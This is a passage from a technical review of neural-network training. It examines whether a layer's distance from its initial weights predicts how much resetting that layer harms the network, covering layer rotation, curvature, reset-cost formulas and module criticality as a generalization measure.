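Dividing a layer's distance by the length of its initial weights removes this problem, because the rescaling multiplies both by the same number. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), which compares image networks with the human visual system, reports this relative change for three convolutional layers. After 40 epochs of ordinary training, it was 29% in the first layer, 90% in the second and 119% in the third. Under predictive coding, a learning rule modelled on theories of the brain, the figures were 2.1%, 7.2% and 0.0%. Resetting the third layer of the predictive coding network could hardly matter, since its weights barely differ from their initial values. The figures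 for the ordinarily trained network don't show which layers are critical, because a layer that changed by 119% might be critical or ambient.

Relative change also has a weakness, because it depends on the size of the initial weights. If a layer starts with weights a hundred times smaller and training takes it to the same final values, its relative change will be far greater. The 2026 study also included networks trained with two other learning rules, but it did not compare their weight changes with the rest because those networks used a different initialization scheme.

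Cosine distance compares the directions of weight vectors and ignores their size. This suits networks with batch normalization, where the size of a layer's weights has little effect because the next step rescales the layer's outputs, as *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* points out. In other networks, a change in size can matter a great deal, and cosine distance doesn't measure it.

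Weight decay and noise from the random batches both move weights without helping the layer learn, and no distance measure can separate this movement from useful movement. The noise moves weights even when there is nothing left to learn. Weight decay shrinks them, which by itself increases the Euclidean distance but leaves the cosine distance at zero.

### Layer rotation and generalization

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did find a strong relation between distance and performance. They studied "layer rotation", the growth during training of the cosine distance between a layer's weights and their initial values. Across five image classification tasks, networks whose layers rotated more also generalized better, with differences of up to 30 percentage points in test accuracy.

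Layca is an algorithm built to study rotation directly by controlling how far each layer turns at every training step. It takes a layer's gradient descent update and removes the part that would only change the weights' length. It then scales the remainder to a chosen fraction of that length, which sets the angle of the turn. Finally, it adds the scaled update to the weights and restores them to their original length.

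The researchers varied both the size of this angle for the whole network and how it was divided among the layers. In one setting the last layer turned about a hundred times as fast as the first, and in another the reverse. On all five tasks, the best networks used the same rate for every layer, with an initial turn of about two degrees per step. Nearly all the layers of those networks finished at a cosine distance of about 1 from their initial weights, or roughly at right angles to them. Two independent random vectors with many entries are also nearly at right angles, so by this measure the trained weights were no more like their initial values than like a fresh random draw.

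Most of the networks classified almost all their training images correctly, including some whose layers had turned very little. The differences in test accuracy therefore mostly reflect generalization rather than a failure to fit the training data. At least one network was an exception, a ResNet-32 whose last layers turned fastest and which reached only 82% training accuracy, according to the tables in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, Carbonnelle's 2022 thesis.

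With ordinary gradient descent, raising the learning rate also increased both rotation and test accuracy at first. At still higher rates, the layers turned further but test accuracy fell. In these cases the layers had turned abruptly, sometimes within a single step, without any improvement on the training data. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer conclude that their rule holds only when rotation accompanies actual learning. The layers stopped turning before they reached a distance of 1 when training used no weight decay. Adding it brought them all to 1, and test accuracy matched the best Layca results.

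A small experiment suggests that a layer's rotation might reflect how clearly its features stand out from the initial noise. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 MNIST digits four times, from the same initial weights but with different rotation rates, and displayed the weights of individual units as images. The units appeared to learn the same features in all four networks, but where the layer had rotated further, the features were clearer and less of the initial noise remained. The researchers displayed only five units and call the result preliminary.

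The same limited search found no later test of the rule apart from the thesis, which presents the same five tasks and acknowledges that other datasets, architectures or training methods could lead to contradictory conclusions. The thesis cites 2021 work by Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, who controlled the rotation of individual neurons and improved performance further. That supports the idea that controlling rotation is useful, but it doesn't test the relation between final distance and accuracy.

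Zhang and colleagues report error rates for networks trained with and without weight decay, which provide some indirect evidence. If weight decay helps by turning the layers further, adding it should usually reduce test error. On ImageNet it reduced the error of all five ResNets, by about three to nine points. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the error of four networks and raised that of four others, including ResNet50 and VGG16. The comparison is inconclusive because nobody measured the rotation of those layers.

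### Comparing training runs and comparing layers

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used layer rotation to compare whole training runs by how good a network each produced, while a reset grid compares the layers within one trained network. Distance from initialization can therefore be strongly related to generalization across runs but only weakly related to which layers are critical within a network. Suppose every layer ends at a cosine distance of 0.3 in one run and 1 in another. We might correctly predict from these distances that the second network generalizes better, but we couldn't use them to tell its critical layers from its ambient ones, because all its layers have the same distance.

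In the rotation experiments, the best networks and those trained with weight decay were close to this extreme case. Resets still showed a pronounced contrast between critical and robust layers when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay to ResNet50, with or without batch normalization. If those layers had also ended up at right angles to their initial weights, cosine distance would have missed the contrast.

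Results from different training algorithms also hint that the layers that move farthest from initialization aren't always the most critical. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that plain gradient descent usually rotates the first layers most, whereas adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, tend to rotate the last layers more. Chatterji and colleagues repeated their ResNet18 experiment with Adam and found a pattern of critical modules similar to that under gradient descent. If Adam also shifted rotation toward the last layers in that network, it changed the ranking of layers by distance but left their ranking by how much resetting them hurts performance much the same. Checking this would take little extra work, since the checkpoints saved for a reset experiment are enough to compute every layer's cosine distance.

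## Why can two layers move equally far and matter unequally?

Two layers can move equally far and matter unequally because distance does not capture the direction in which the weights moved or how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In the example below, undoing one displacement raises the loss a hundred times as much as undoing another of the same length. Features of a network's design, such as shortcuts around a layer and normalization after it, can produce such differences.

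### Deriving the reset cost

Let θ be the trained weights of the whole network and L its loss. Let D_l be the displacement of layer l, with zeros for all the other layers. Resetting layer l gives the weights θ − D_l, so

reset cost = L(θ − D_l) − L(θ).

A straight line connects the trained weights to the reset ones. It passes through the points θ − sD_l as s grows from 0 to 1. Let g_l be the gradient for layer l, which lists how fast the loss rises as each of the layer's weights increases. A small step ds along the line changes the loss by −g_l · D_l ds. Adding up the steps gives

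reset cost = −∫₀¹ g_l(θ − sD_l) · D_l ds.

The formula is exact for a smooth loss, however long the line. Training took a different path, and adding up the loss changes along that path measures something different. The formula doesn't apply to the error rates in Zhang and colleagues' grids, because an error rate counts wrong answers and has no useful gradient.

The integral requires the gradient at every point on the line. A second-order approximation uses only quantities at the trained weights:

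reset cost ≈ −g_l · D_l + ½ D_lᵀ H_l D_l.

Here H_l is the layer's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. It covers only that layer's weights, which is enough for resetting one layer, but resetting several at once also involves terms between layers. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the first term vanishes. In practice the term is small but not zero, because training stops before reaching the minimum and weight decay keeps the weights slightly away from it.

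The second term is easier to interpret when we split the displacement into mutually perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λ_i. If p_i is the share of the squared length of D_l that lies along direction i, then

½ D_lᵀ H_l D_l = ½ ‖D_l‖² (p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + …).

Distance determines only the factor ‖D_l‖² in the formula. Two layers with equal distances can have different curvatures, or their displacements can lie along different directions. The formula also explains the rescaling example in the previous section. Making a layer's weights ten times as large multiplies its distance by 10 and divides its curvatures by 100, so resetting the layer increases the loss by the same amount as before.

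The bracket's expected value is the layer's average curvature for a displacement in a random direction, but it rises to the largest curvature in the worst direction. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Layers Matter* that the largest curvature in a layer with m weights can be up to m times the average. Trained networks typically have a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones, so the bracket can vary enormously with the direction of the displacement.

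Moser and colleagues also measured this for real displacements, in networks that learned a second task after a first. They compared the second-order rise in the first task's loss with the rise that could have resulted from moving each layer the same distance in its direction of greatest curvature. This worst-case rise was about 780 times the second-order rise for the real displacements in a ResNet-18 and 950 times in a ResNet-50, though the ratio varied widely between runs. The displacements started from trained weights rather than random ones, but they show how much distance and peak curvature can overstate the rise in loss when direction is ignored.

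Distance fails in a similar way in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026), which studies how many random directions training needs to reach a low loss. In five artificial quadratic problems, a prediction from the curvatures and the distance to the solution was between 1.1 and 17.5 times too high. Adding the assumption, correct for these problems, that the displacement was spread evenly over all directions reduced the error to at most 1.1%.

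### Two displacements of equal length

Suppose a linear unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, but x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 0.01, so their covariance matrix is diag(1, 0.01). If the trained weights fit the data perfectly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian equals this covariance matrix.

If training moved the weights by (1, 0), undoing this makes each prediction wrong by x₁, and the loss is half the average of x₁², or 0.5. If training moved them by (0, 1), undoing this makes each prediction wrong by x₂, and the loss is 0.005.

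| Displacement | Length | Reset cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0.5 |

The second-order formula is exact here, because the squared error of a linear unit is a quadratic function of its weights.

With plain gradient descent, the weight that matters more also moves farther at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the variance of its input. Suppose both weights start at a distance of 1 from their best values and the learning rate is 0.1. After 44 steps, the first weight has covered 99% of its distance and the second only 4%. With enough steps, the second weight also reaches its best value. Both weights have then moved equally far, but resetting the first still raises the loss 100 times as much as resetting the second. Adam scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so it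 would move both weights at nearly the same rate from the start.

### When the approximation fails

The second-order formula approximates the loss near the trained weights, and its error grows with the cube of the distance from them. A full reset is a large step. If a layer's trained weights are at right angles to its initial weights and have the same length, the displacement is 41% longer than the trained weights.

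If the loss is a quadratic with its minimum at the trained weights, moving a layer halfway back to its initial weights should raise the loss a quarter as much as moving it all the way, and the loss should never fall as the layer moves back. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) moved one block of a ResNet-18 at a time along the straight line between its initial and trained weights, keeping the rest of the network trained. For some blocks, the loss fell steadily on the way to the trained weights. For others, it rose along part of the way, forming a barrier that such a quadratic can't describe.

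The loss can also level off. When Vlaar and Frankle moved the whole network along the line from its initial weights to its trained weights, the loss stayed on a plateau until close to the trained end. Extrapolating from the curvature at the trained weights would greatly overestimate how much the loss rises when the network is reset to its initial weights.

The distance a network moves doesn't reliably predict even whether the approximation will work. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) reports that networks that moved farther were more likely to have barriers on the line between their initial and final weights, but Vlaar and Frankle found that this doesn't hold in general. In their tests of ResNet-18s trained at three fixed learning rates, the loss fell steadily along the line for the highest and lowest rates but not for the middle one, although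 they expected the highest rate to move the network farthest.

The effect of changing the final classifier is easier to predict. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) points out that if only the final layer's weights change, and the loss is convex in those weights, the loss provably changes steadily along the line. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets this condition. If the trained final layer minimizes the loss given the layers below, no step back toward its initial weights can lower the loss. The second-order formula may still misestimate how much the loss rises.

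### A test on trained networks

In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related formula on displacements between two trained networks. They made two copies of a partly trained network and finished training each separately. They then replaced one layer in each copy with a mixture of that layer's weights from both. The layer-wise barrier is the resulting increase in loss, taken as a weighted average over the two copies.

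Let Δ_l be the difference between the two copies' weights in layer l, and let α be the second copy's share of the mixture. If the layer's Hessian is similar in both copies, then

barrier ≈ ½ α(1 − α) Δ_lᵀ H_l Δ_l.

The barrier is highest for an equal mixture, where it is ⅛ Δ_lᵀ H_l Δ_l. This matches the formula for the increase in loss from a reset, since going halfway raises the loss by a quarter of ½ Δ_lᵀ H_l Δ_l.

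Singh and colleagues computed the full Hessian over the CIFAR-10 training set for a ResNet18 without batch normalization. The predicted barriers closely matched the measured ones. They found that a good match required both the Hessian term and the distance between the weights in further experiments, which included batch normalization and copies that separated at different epochs.

This is good evidence that curvature and distance together can predict the effect of changing one layer, but it is weaker evidence for resets. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at both ends of the line, as it is for two fully trained networks. A layer's initial weights are generally not at a minimum, so for a reset the assumption fails at that end.

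### Directions that the inputs rarely occupy

The two-input example extends to whole layers. Let ΔW be the change in a layer's weight matrix, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. The mean squared change in the layer's output is then

tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ),

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. *BARQ* (2026) proves this for the errors that come from quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. If Σ is diagonal, the formula multiplies each squared weight change by the mean square of the input that the weight acts on. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the result matches plain weight distance only when the inputs are equally strong in every direction.

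Inputs to hidden layers are rarely so even. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they share a strong common component. Suppose 256 units receive independent standard normal signals, apply ReLU, and send the results to the next layer. Raising all 256 incoming weights of a unit in that next layer by the same amount changes its output about 120 times as much, in mean square, as a weight change of the same length whose entries add up to zero. A layer can therefore move far in ways that barely affect its output on real data.

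A change in a layer's output doesn't translate directly into loss, because later layers may respond strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) gives an approximation for the combined effect in language models. It uses perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct next word less probability. For small weight changes, the rise in perplexity is the sum over layers of

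c_l × (‖ΔW_l‖ / ‖W_l‖)²,

where c_l is a constant that differs between layers. Two layers with equal relative distances can therefore differ in cost by the ratio of their constants. The formula leaves out direction, which is more reasonable for small rounding errors than for the large, systematic changes that training makes.

### Shortcuts that outweigh the layer

Zhang and colleagues suggested that some residual blocks tolerate fresh random weights because their shortcuts dominate. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the block's own contribution F(x) is a tenth as long as its input x, and that the reset replaces F(x) with an unrelated vector of the same length. The block's output, x + F(x), then changes by about 14% of the length of x. In a layer without a shortcut, F(x) is the whole output, and the same replacement changes it by about 141% of its length. If the loss rises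 with the square of the relative change, the reset raises the loss about a hundredth as much with the shortcut as without it, even though the weights moved equally far.

The size of F(x) alone doesn't determine how much it matters, because direction matters for outputs as well as for weights. A small F(x) might supply exactly the feature that later layers use to tell cats from dogs, and losing it would then greatly reduce accuracy.

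### Normalization after the layer

Part of a layer's movement can have no effect on the network's output, because normalization cancels changes in the overall size of the layer's weights. Suppose training doubled every weight in a layer. The layer's distance from initialization would be half the length of its trained weights, but resetting it would not change the network's output.

Batch normalization cancels such changes only when it computes the mean and spread from the current batch. If the network uses a stored mean μ and spread σ instead, halving the layer's weights changes a normalized output from (z − μ)/σ to (z/2 − μ)/σ. The new outputs have half the intended spread, and their average is off by μ/(2σ). This faulty rescaling is the possible reason given earlier for why VGG16 lost its robust layers.

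Vlaar and Frankle found that the stored averages play an important part in how the loss changes along a convolutional block's path. An experimenter could recompute them after each reset, without training any weights, to see how much of the damage remains.

Normalization can also strengthen the effect of a shortcut. In many transformers, each block normalizes the running sum of earlier outputs before using it. If the sum is ten times as long at one block as at another, an equal change in that block's output changes what later blocks receive only about a tenth as much.

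### Wide networks

In very wide networks, every layer moves little relative to its size, and small differences in distance are therefore a poor guide to how much each layer matters. For example, a unit might have n inputs of size 1 and initial weights of typical size 1/√n. If training changes each weight by 1/n, with the same sign as its input, the unit's output changes by 1. With 256 inputs, each weight changes by about 6% of its initial size. With 65,536 inputs, each weight changes by only about 0.4%, but the output still changes by 1.

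If the weight changes had the same size but random signs, the output would typically change only 1/√n as much. With 256 inputs, that is 1/16, or 1/256 after squaring. Two layers can therefore move the same small distance but have very different effects, and the possible difference grows with width.

In the limiting theory of wide networks, the weights move so little that the output is nearly a linear function of them:

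f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + J₁(x) · D₁ + J₂(x) · D₂ + …

Here f₀ is the untrained network's output, and J_l measures how strongly the output responds to each weight of layer l at initialization. Resetting a layer removes its term from the sum. If the trained network fits the data perfectly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the reset cost is half the average of (J_l(x) · D_l)². A layer is ambient when this product is small, regardless of how far the layer moved compared with other layers.

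### Curvature before and after training

Which layers have the highest curvature can change during training. Moser and colleagues measured the largest curvature in each part of several networks, which determines the greatest second-order rise in loss that moving that part a given distance could cause. This curvature doesn't measure the effect of resetting a layer, because it doesn't account for how the layer moved.

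| Part of a trained ResNet-50 | Largest curvature |
|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 39 |
| Stage 1 | 3,167 |
| Stage 2 | 519 |
| Stage 3 | 139 |
| Stage 4 | 58 |
| Final classifier | 24 |

At random initialization, the largest curvature instead rose steadily with depth, from about 301 in the first convolution to about 127,000 in the final classifier. Moser and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained a version of ResNet-50 for smaller images from scratch. Before training, the largest curvature was higher in the classifier (32,600) than in the last stage (11,500), but after the first task it was lower (1.9 compared with 21.2).

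The trained profile doesn't by itself explain why early layers are often critical. Moving equally far in the steepest direction would raise the loss about 135 times as much in stage 1 of the ResNet-50 as in its classifier, but the comparison with the worst case showed that real displacements are mostly not in the steepest directions. A reset network also has one untrained layer among trained ones, so neither the initial nor the trained profile describes it.

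The pattern has exceptions. An image transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than ImageNet, had its highest curvature in a late block, whereas the same architecture peaked at its first layer after two other kinds of training. The absolute values also depend on the test. Moser and colleagues replaced the pretrained networks' 1,000-class output layer with a 100-class one, so the loss they measured may not have been at a minimum. Still, the reversal shows that an experimenter can't measure curvature once, before training, and use it to calculate from the distance a layer moved how much resetting it would harm the network.

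### Do later layers matter less because their gradients are smaller?

Another explanation is that later layers learn less because they receive weaker gradients. *CascadeFormer* (Ahmad, Cao and Yun, 2026) tested this in language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured a layer's importance by how much perplexity rose when the layer was bypassed. Bypassing removes the layer's contribution, whereas a reset replaces it with that of the untrained layer.

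Layers with larger gradients during training tended to be more important, with a rank correlation of 0.62 in a 16-layer language model and 0.83 in a ResNet-50. The researchers then trained a language model while scaling up each layer's gradient at every step to the same length as the largest one. If weak gradients were the reason the later layers mattered less, this should have made those layers more important, but they became less important.

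Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the later layers' gradients are large enough but not varied enough. In a residual network, an early layer's gradient combines signals that come back through all the blocks above it, while the last layer receives very few. By their count, the number of signals in an eight-layer model falls from nine at the first layer to two at the last. When they raised the number by running the last four layers two, three, three and five times in a row, respectively, with the same weights each time, those layers became more important.

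The training algorithm weakens the evidence from the first experiment. The models used AdamW, which, like Adam, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying all of a layer's gradients by a constant would barely change its steps. The multipliers in the experiment varied over time, so they had some effect, but they may not have moved the later layers any farther. The result doesn't show what would happen if later layers moved as far as early ones.

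The result of the second experiment has another possible explanation. Bypassing a layer that runs five times presumably removes five steps of computation instead of one, and that alone could make the layer more important, even if the variety of its gradients made no difference.

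## How far back toward its initial weights can a layer be moved?

Some layers can be moved all the way back to their initial weights without pushing the network's error past a chosen limit, while others can be moved only part of the way. Chatterji and colleagues measured this by moving one module at a time along the straight line from its trained weights to its initial ones, adding random noise to see how precisely the weights had to be set. They combined the results into a score called module criticality. The score, summed over a network's modules, ranked nine architectures by generalization better than older measures did, although nine networks are too few to establish much.

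### Moving one module along the line

If D_l is the displacement of module l, the points on the line are

θ_l(α) = θ_l⁰ + α D_l.

The module has its trained weights at α = 1, its initial weights at α = 0, and the midpoint of the two at α = 0.5. All other modules keep their trained weights.

Chatterji and colleagues did this in a ResNet18 for a critical module, a non-critical module and all the modules together. In each case, training error, test error and training loss rose steadily as α fell. In their full resets, the pattern of critical modules stayed similar with Adam and with Fixup, an initialization scheme that lets residual networks train without normalization.

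The rise isn't steady in every network. Vlaar and Frankle found barriers on the line for some blocks of a ResNet-18. They moved whole blocks at a time and used batch normalization, which made barriers more common in their tests. Chatterji and colleagues moved single convolutions and trained their ResNets without batch normalization. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Barriers also tended to be higher in deeper ResNets, so the steady rise in a ResNet-18 may not carry over to a ResNet-101.

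At each point on the line, Chatterji and colleagues also added random noise to every weight in the module, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the error stays low even when σ is large, many nearby settings of the weights work about as well, so the module lies in a wide valley of the loss rather than a narrow one, where a little noise would ruin the network.

### The definition of module criticality

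The experimenter first chooses a limit ε for the training error, such as 10%. The criticality of module l is then

μ_l = the minimum over α and σ of α² ‖D_l‖² / σ²,

where the only pairs of α and σ that count are those for which the training error, averaged over the noise, is at most ε. Both α and σ must lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the scores of all the modules gives the network criticality.

Distance from initialization is one of three factors in this formula. Multiplying it by α gives the distance that remains after the module has moved back toward its initial weights. Dividing by σ² lowers the score of a module that tolerates noise. The formula takes a minimum because moving closer to the initial weights can conflict with tolerating noise. A module may be able to move closer only by entering a narrower part of the valley.

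In this invented example, two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. The table gives the most noise each module tolerates at four points on the line, and the resulting ratio.

| α | Noise A tolerates | Ratio for A | Noise B tolerates | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 62,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 6,400 | 0.04 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 62,500 |
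| 0.1 | 0.08 | 156 | Error above the limit | None |

If these are the only points to choose from, module A scores 156 and module B scores 40,000, or 256 times as much. A factor of 64 comes from A moving much closer to its initial weights, and a factor of 4 from A tolerating twice as much noise. B's score is lowest at α = 0.8, because moving B closer to its initial weights would reduce its tolerance for noise faster than it reduces the remaining distance.

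A module scores zero if its error is below the limit after a full reset, however far training moved its weights, because α can be 0. This holds even if the error exceeds the limit at points between the initial and trained weights, because the definition limits the error only at the chosen point.

The score also avoids the rescaling problem described earlier. If we make one module's weights ten times as large and compensate in the next module, the first module's distance and the noise it tolerates both grow tenfold. The ratio stays the same unless σ reaches its upper limit of 1.

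### How criticality differs from reset cost

Module criticality and reset cost measure different things, as the quadratic approximation from the previous section shows. Let R be the cost of fully resetting a module, H_l its Hessian and tr(H_l) the sum of its curvatures in all directions. Let ε limit the loss instead of the error, and let the trained loss be zero. Moving the module back to α raises the loss by (1 − α)²R, and the noise raises it by ½σ² tr(H_l) on average. If R is greater than ε, the best choice of α is 1 − ε/R, and the score is

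μ_l = ½ ‖D_l‖² tr(H_l) (1/ε − 1/R).

If R is less than ε, the score is zero. With ε = 0.1, the linear unit from the previous section has the following scores.

| Displacement | Length | Reset cost | Module criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0.5 | 404 |

The first two displacements have the same length, but only the first scores above zero. The first and third have the same R, but the third scores a hundred times as much because it is ten times as long. Once R is far above ε, increasing R further hardly changes the score. With ε at 0.1, the last bracket in the formula is 8 when R is 0.5 and 9.8 when R is 5. The score therefore separates modules that can return to their initial weights from those that can't, but among those that can't, it mostly reflects distance and total curvature. Real resets are often too large for the quadratic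 approximation, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

### The link to generalization

Chatterji and colleagues expected that a network would generalize better if its weights could be moved closer to their initial values. If no weight could leave its initial value, training could produce only one function, which would do equally badly on training and test data. The less the weights need to move, the smaller the set of functions that training can effectively produce.

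They made this precise with PAC-Bayes theory, which deals with networks whose weights are drawn at random from a probability distribution. The experimenter fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data, and may use the data to choose a second, the posterior. The average test error under the posterior is at most the average training error plus a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the posterior differs from the prior.

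Here the prior is a bell curve centred on the initial weights, which don't depend on the data. The posterior is centred on the point α of the line and has spread σ. If both curves have the same spread, their divergence is

α² ‖D_l‖² / (2σ²),

which is half the ratio in the definition of criticality. The experimenter chooses σ from the data, however, while the prior's spread has to be fixed in advance. Chatterji and colleagues deal with this by listing many possible spreads beforehand and paying a small extra penalty for picking the best one. For n training examples, the resulting bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

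average test error ≤ average training error + √( (¼ S + log(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1) ).

Here S is the sum over modules of k_l log(1 + α_l² ‖D_l‖² / (k_l σ_l²)), where k_l is the number of weights in module l. Since log(1 + x) is never more than x, S is at most the sum of the ratios α_l² ‖D_l‖² / σ_l².

This bound applies to the network after its weights have been moved and noise added, not to the original network. To extend it to the original, Chatterji and colleagues conjecture that, for almost any realistic data, moving a trained network's weights back toward their initial values and adding noise doesn't lower its test error. In their ResNet18, test error rose steadily as the weights moved along the line toward their initial values, which supports the conjecture, but they haven't proved it. A network that has overfitted its training data might be an exception, since undoing part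 of its training might improve it.

The score also differs from the bound because it uses values of α and σ found for each module separately, whereas the bound requires the error to stay below the limit when all the modules move and receive noise at once.

Even with the conjecture, the bound is too loose to be useful for the networks they tested. Among the nine architectures in their ranking test, a ResNet34 has the lowest network criticality on CIFAR-10, at 170,000. With 50,000 training images and an error limit of 10%, the bound on its test error is 102% before adding the smaller terms. The same calculation gives about 81% for a narrow ResNet18 with a criticality of 100,000, although its test error was 6.27 points above its training error. The theory gives a reason to try ranking networks by criticality, but we need experiments to find out whether the ranking is any good.

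### Ranking nine architectures

As a simpler first check, Chatterji and colleagues compared a ResNet18 trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels with one trained after they had replaced 20% of the labels at random. The second network had a higher error (35%, against 4.62% for the first) and a higher network criticality. But they also trained it without the usual random flips and crops of the images, so the labels weren't the only difference between the two networks.

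For the main test, they trained nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They stopped training once the loss fell below 0.19 on CIFAR-10 or 0.25 on CIFAR-100. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of many earlier layers. FCN I and FCN II are fully connected networks with two hidden layers. FCN I has 5,000 units in its first hidden layer and 1,000 in its second, and FCN II has twice as many in each. Generalization error is the test error minus the training error. The error limit for criticality was 10%.

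| Network | CIFAR-10: generalization error (%) | CIFAR-10: criticality (thousands) | CIFAR-100: generalization error (%) | CIFAR-100: criticality (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.61 | 220 | 30.6 | 1,600 |
| ResNet34 | 6.3 | 170 | 29.3 | 1,400 |
| ResNet50 | 6.6 | 180 | 31.1 | 1,900 |
| ResNet101 | 6.4 | 630 | 25.5 | 1,300 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.8 | 410 | 35.3 | 2,600 |
| VGG11 | 8.51 | 280 | 43.5 | 240 |
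| VGG16 | 7.47 | 270 | 32.69 | 4,600 |
| FCN I | 29.83 | 5,700 | 57.59 | 12,000 |
| FCN II | 26.45 | 6,200 | 53.17 | 23,000 |

They compared the two orderings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of networks ranked the same way in both orderings minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

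The next table gives tau for three measures. The middle one is criticality with α fixed at 1, so each module keeps its trained weights except for added noise. The last two columns, calculated from the published values, leave out the two fully connected networks.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, all nine | CIFAR-100, all nine | CIFAR-10, seven convolutional | CIFAR-100, seven convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
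| Summed squared distance | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Distance and noise, with α = 1 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Network criticality | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Network criticality did best on both datasets. Most of its advantage came from letting the modules move back toward their initial weights. Adding only noise to the distance measure raised tau slightly on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on CIFAR-100.

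Nine networks form only 36 pairs, and the gap between 0.55 and 0.38 amounts to three of those pairs. The distances printed in the paper give 0.33 rather than 0.38 on CIFAR-10, which would make the gap four pairs. A measure unrelated to generalization would reach 0.55 or more about one time in 45, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the fully connected networks generalize much worse than the rest, so any measure that places them last gets 14 pairs right. Among the seven convolutional networks, an unrelated measure would match criticality's 0.33 about one time in five. The second dataset adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same nine architectures are tested on it.

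A single entry can also change tau considerably. VGG11 has the lowest criticality of all nine networks on CIFAR-100, although it generalizes worst of the seven convolutional ones. Its reported score of 240,000 may be a misprint, since Chatterji and colleagues write that their measure correctly ranks ResNet101 first. If the true score were 2.4 million, tau would be 0.78 instead of 0.55.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared measures of this kind on more than 10,000 trained models. With that many models, researchers can vary one training choice at a time and check whether a measure still correlates with generalization.

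When Chatterji and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet18, criticality failed to predict which networks would generalize better. On CIFAR-10, the generalization error fell from 6.27% to 2.88% as the network became eight times as wide, while network criticality rose from 100,000 to 670,000. Tau was −1, the worst possible value, for criticality and for every other measure they tried. On CIFAR-100, it was −0.66 for criticality and −0.33 for distance. The bound based on counting parameters had the same weakness. A network with more weights tends to have a larger summed distance, and its extra tolerance for noise evidently didn't make up for that.

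The ranking test also compares whole networks, not the layers inside them, so it doesn't measure how well the individual scores identify the layers that matter most. Their sum could track generalization well even if the individual scores were a poor guide to those layers.

### Criticality in fine-tuned networks

In transfer learning, a network trains on one task (pretraining) and then on another (fine-tuning). In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches, using 50,000 training images each time. They compared these networks with others trained on the same images from random weights. For a fine-tuned network, the "initial" weights are the pretrained ones, so a reset undoes only the fine-tuning.

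They changed the measurement in three ways. First, they followed the path that training took, using saved checkpoints, as well as the straight line. Both paths gave useful pictures of the valleys, even though training never followed the straight line. Second, they started from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy as well as from the final one. They found the best checkpoint a better starting point, which matters for the X-ray networks because they overfitted late in training. Third, they scaled the noise to the size of each module's weights, so that a given noise level disturbs every module by the same proportion.

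The valleys became narrower from the input toward the output, so higher modules were more critical. Neyshabur and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that lower layers detect general features, such as edges, while higher layers specialize in the task. In the VGG networks, the lower layers were the critical ones, but resetting them returned them to random weights, whereas resetting the lower layers of a fine-tuned network returns them to weights that already detect useful features.

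The final classifier was critical in the fine-tuned networks, as the researchers expected. It is the only layer that starts fine-tuning from random weights. In the digit classifier, the layers below could adapt to an arbitrary final layer from the first step of training. Fine-tuned layers usually move less than layers trained from scratch. On the photographs, clip art and sketches, the fine-tuned networks ended at most a third as far from their starting weights as the networks trained from scratch. But on the X-rays, the fine-tuned network moved slightly farther.

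Modules in networks trained from scratch were more sensitive, and their valleys had a transition point between the best checkpoint and the initial weights, where the valley was narrower than on either side. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the module may have passed from one low-loss region, or basin, to another at this point, but they say this is unclear. They judged these patterns by eye from heat maps, most of them for the X-ray task, and didn't repeat the ranking test with their revised score.

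### Later tests of the measure

A limited search found no repeat of the ranking test on a larger set of networks. Related measures give some idea of how such a test might turn out.

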